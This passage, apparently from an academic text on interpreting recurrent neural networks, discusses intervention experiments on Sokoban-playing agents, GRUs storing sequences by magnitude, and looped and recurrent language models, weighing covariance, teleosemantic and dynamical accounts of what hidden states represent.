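None of the three accounts implies that the lower state loses its content because a change of 0.6 fails to flip it. The state still correlates with the shut door, its training history is the same, and an attractor would be expected to resist such a change. A null result is evidence against a label only if the change was large enough to cross a boundary. Investigators therefore need to report the size of a change, when they made it, how often they repeated it, and how long they waited before measuring its effect. The wait matters because a state can return to its attractor after briefly changing the output.

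A very large change is harmless in the latch, because tanh brings any value back between −1 and 1 at the next step. But in a larger network, it may produce a state that never occurs in normal use, so the output may change for reasons unrelated to the label. When Taufeeque and colleagues set α too high in their steering experiments, the network could start acting at random.

In a multistable network, using a target value, as in their formula, usually works better than adding a fixed amount. Raising h to at least 0.1 flips the latch from anywhere in the lower basin, but adding 0.6 flips it only from states near the boundary. The investigator must still find the boundary.

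### Altering the plans of a Sokoban player

Sokoban is a puzzle in which a player pushes boxes onto targets in a small walled grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so a single wrong push can make a level unsolvable. Several groups have studied a type of recurrent network that learns the game from rewards alone, without a built-in model of how boxes move. The best-studied version has three recurrent layers, which run three times before each move. Its hidden state is laid out like the board, with 32 values per layer for each square.

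In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to predict the direction from which the agent would next enter each square and the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. These probes did far better than similar probes given only the board, and their combined predictions often formed a connected route from a box to a target.

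To test whether the network used these plans, they designed levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and the vector for the appropriate direction at the start of the long one. An intervention counted as a success if the agent solved the level by the long route. They tested interventions on the agent's route in 200 levels and on a box's route in another 200, and compared the results with those for random vectors of similar size.

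| Layer changed | Agent's route, probe vectors | Agent's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

This is strong evidence that the network uses what the probes found, though the success of random vectors shows why a baseline is necessary. The experimenters repeated the "never" part of the change at every step, so the results don't show that an altered plan would have lasted without this repetition.

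Taufeeque and colleagues had studied this in 2024 on harder, ordinary levels. When they stopped steering towards a poor plan, the network usually found a better one and followed it. When two plans were equally good, steering could lock the network into one of them. The latch would behave this way if a poor plan lay well inside another plan's basin and two equal plans lay near a boundary. But they changed the activations at only one square at a time, and suspect that information elsewhere in the network still contradicted the change. They also didn't map any basins, so the comparison is only suggestive.

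Their results also show that a probe can decode information from the network's state even when steering with that probe rarely changes the agent's action as intended. They scored each probe with F1, an accuracy measure that also accounts for missed cases and has a maximum of 100. The probe for box directions scored 86.4, and steering with it changed the agent's action as intended in 49.3% of cases. The probe for which box would move next scored 74.2, but steering with it worked in only 5.5% of cases. The success rate for box directions rises to 82.5% if the network only has to take any one of three alternative directions, excluding pushes that would obviously ruin the level.

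A year later, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, read the same network's plans without probes. They inspected all 96 channels (each a set of values covering the whole board) and labelled 59 as "path channels", which are active on squares where a box or the agent will later move in a certain direction. They then erased what the channels had stored from earlier steps, while letting them respond to the current board. Erasing the path channels reduced the share of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37. Erasing a random 37 of the path channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the larger number of path channels doesn't fully explain the difference.

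Directly changing the box channels altered the agent's action in 86.3% of cases, slightly more than the 82.5% for interventions using the box probe. The difference was much larger for the agent's own movements, at 53.2% for the channels and 20.7% for the probe. Taufeeque and colleagues explain that the probes also put weight on channels that merely correlated with the plan.

The channels that pass the next action to the network's output had the highest score, 99.7%, but this does not make them the best candidates for representing the plan. Interventions are most reliable when little remains between them and the output, so scores tend to be higher for channels closer to the output. Correlation has a similar bias, since it tends to be strongest with the nearest cause.

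The same study found that plans compete. When a box had two equally good routes, the plans for both were active at first, and then the slightly stronger plan suppressed the other. After the experimenters removed the connections between the two sets of channels, both plans stayed active. This is good evidence for a dynamical explanation of how the network chooses. That explanation holds whether or not the activations are about boxes.

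The accounts differ over when a plan is wrong. On a covariance account, activity for "right" at a square is about the push that usually follows, so it is wrong if the network later changes its plan and pushes the box elsewhere. On a teleosemantic account, the activity persisted through training because the resulting pushes solved levels, so it might mean that pushing right here is a good way to reach a target, or be an instruction to push right. When Bush and colleagues made the agent take the long route, the altered state was accurate if it was a forecast, but wrong if it was a claim about the best route. Their experiment doesn't show which content the state had, because they counted an intervention as successful whenever the agent solved the level by the long route.

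How soon a plan can be altered can depend on the network's design. *Temporal Recurrence Favors Fewer Layers* (2026) used the probes for the agent's moves to compare related recurrent networks with one to eight layers. At first, the decoded plan was more complete in the four-layer network than in the two-layer one. But the two-layer network kept planning over the following moves, and the two solved almost the same share of levels. This was a decoding study, so it doesn't show how much either network relied on the plan. But it suggests that an intervention at the first move might fail in the two-layer network just because the relevant part of the plan isn't there yet.

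### Sequences stored by magnitude

An intervention can also fail because it has the wrong form. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations* (2024), Csordás, Manning and colleagues trained GRUs to read up to nine random symbols, drawn from a set of 30, and then repeat them. The networks had between 48 and 1,024 hidden units, and even the smallest reproduced 95% of the sequences perfectly.

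The researchers tested the obvious hypothesis that each position in the sequence had its own set of directions in the space of hidden states. They learned a rotation of the hidden state that best separated the positions. They then patched the part for one or more positions from one sequence's hidden state into another's and checked whether the network repeated the right mixture of the two sequences. They also tried this method with pairs of neighbouring symbols.

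| Hidden units | Linear patch, single symbols | Linear patch, pairs | Change scaled by position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | 0% | 1% | 83% |
| 64 | 0% | 1% | 87% |
| 128 | 1% | 54% | 89% |
| 256 | 18% | 97% | 91% |
| 512 | 91% | 100% | 95% |
| 1,024 | 100% | 100% | 94% |

The smallest networks could repeat the symbols, so they had stored them, but not in separate directions. Their gates closed gradually as the sequence went on, so they stored the symbol at each position at a different scale. The successful intervention replaced symbol A with symbol B by adding the difference between their learned vectors, multiplied by a factor that depended on the position.

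The halving unit introduced earlier, which moves halfway towards its input at each step, works in a similar way. After three inputs, its value is

h = x(1)/8 + x(2)/4 + x(3)/2.

Consider a unit that starts at 0 and, at each step, averages its current value with the new input. After the inputs 1, 1, 0, its value is 0.375. To change the second input from 1 to 0, we subtract 0.25 and get 0.125, the value that the inputs 1, 0, 0 would have produced. A patch cannot make this change by replacing the value along one direction, because the unit has only one direction and replacing its value replaces the contributions of all three inputs.

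The hidden state carries information about each symbol, and training favoured networks that kept this information because it allowed them to repeat the sequence. Small and large networks can therefore represent the same symbols on both the covariance and teleosemantic accounts, so the experiment gives no reason to prefer either. It does count against the assumption that a vehicle must have its own direction in the state space. Researchers who accepted that assumption would have concluded that the small networks represented no individual symbols.

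A dynamical account can also predict how noise damages memories. In the halving unit, an error of 0.1 is nearly as large as the oldest input's contribution of 0.125 but much smaller than the newest one's 0.5, so noise should destroy older memories before newer ones. In a network that stores inputs in separate, equally large subspaces, noise should affect the memories more evenly. Csordás and colleagues didn't test this, and the results would be evidence about the vehicles more than about their content.

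It is unclear how far the result extends. The larger GRUs used separate directions, although the scaled changes also worked on them. Geiger and colleagues wrote in 2025 that nobody had yet found a nonlinearly stored causal variable in a pretrained large language model.

### Looped transformers and recurrent layers

Barez and colleagues list transferring interpretability methods beyond transformers as an open problem in the field. Looped transformers are an intermediate case between standard transformers and recurrent networks. In *Scaling up Test-Time Compute with Latent Reasoning* (2025), Geiping, McLeish and colleagues trained a 3.5-billion-parameter language model that runs one block of layers repeatedly before choosing each token. The state starts as random noise, and the block receives the token's input again at every pass. For many tokens, the state converged to a fixed point. For some,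 including numerals in arithmetic problems, it orbited, and for others it drifted steadily in one direction. The same pattern appeared from different random starting states.

This matters for interventions because a model that loses the effect of its starting state may also lose the effect of a patch. Consider a single unit that follows h(t+1) = 0.5h(t) + e, where e is the token's input. It settles at 2e from any starting value, and ten passes reduce any change to h to about a thousandth of its original size. A bigger change would not help, as it would in the latch, because this unit has no boundary to cross. An investigator would have to change h shortly before the output, repeat the change at every pass, or change e itself. In an orbit, a change might last as a shift in timing, with the state following the same loop but reaching each point earlier or later.

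Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, tried to decode this model's intermediate passes on arithmetic problems. One of their methods applies the model's output layer to an intermediate state to see which token the model would produce if it stopped there. They found only limited evidence that the model computed intermediate results before the final answer. Their results also depended heavily on the decoding method and on which layer within the loop they examined.

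On a covariance account, a state may still carry information about an intermediate result that a decoder can't recover from it. A teleosemantic account gives a reason to expect intermediate states to represent the answer so far, because Geiping and colleagues varied the number of passes at random during training, and many of those states had therefore been the last one before the output. On a dynamical account, the thing to explain is the whole approach to the fixed point, or the whole orbit, and there is no reason to expect a separate result at each pass. The decoding results fit the teleosemantic and dynamical accounts better than they fit a hidden step-by-step calculation, but they can't distinguish between the two accounts.

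There is more evidence from interventions on recurrent language models. Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, found that steering methods developed for transformers also worked on Mamba and RWKV models, and that one could steer through the recurrent state itself. These layers should respond to changes differently from the latch. In a layer whose next state is a linear function of the current one, a change δ fades or persists according to

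δ(t+1) = A(t+1) δ(t),

where the matrix A(t+1) depends on the input at that step. If the inputs stay the same, doubling the change doubles its effect at every later step, and the state's value beforehand makes no difference. A small change therefore has a small effect in place of none, although the rest of the model may still contain thresholds.

The hybrid-model experiment by Afendulev, Dontsov and colleagues, described at the start, was in effect a patch that replaced the whole recurrent state with one from another text. A probe might well find both the answer's value and its language in that state, so on a purely covariance-based account the state could represent both. The swap shows that, in this task, only the answer's language depends on the state.

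But the state could control the language in several ways. It might represent the requested language, be an instruction to use that language, or simply put the rest of the model into a different mode. A teleosemantic account could favour either of the first two, because answering in the requested language would have been useful in training. A dynamical account needs only the third. The swap gives the same result in each case. A further swap, using the state from a text that asks for French without naming it (for example, as the language spoken in Marseille), could at least test whether the state carries the language or just the wording of the request.
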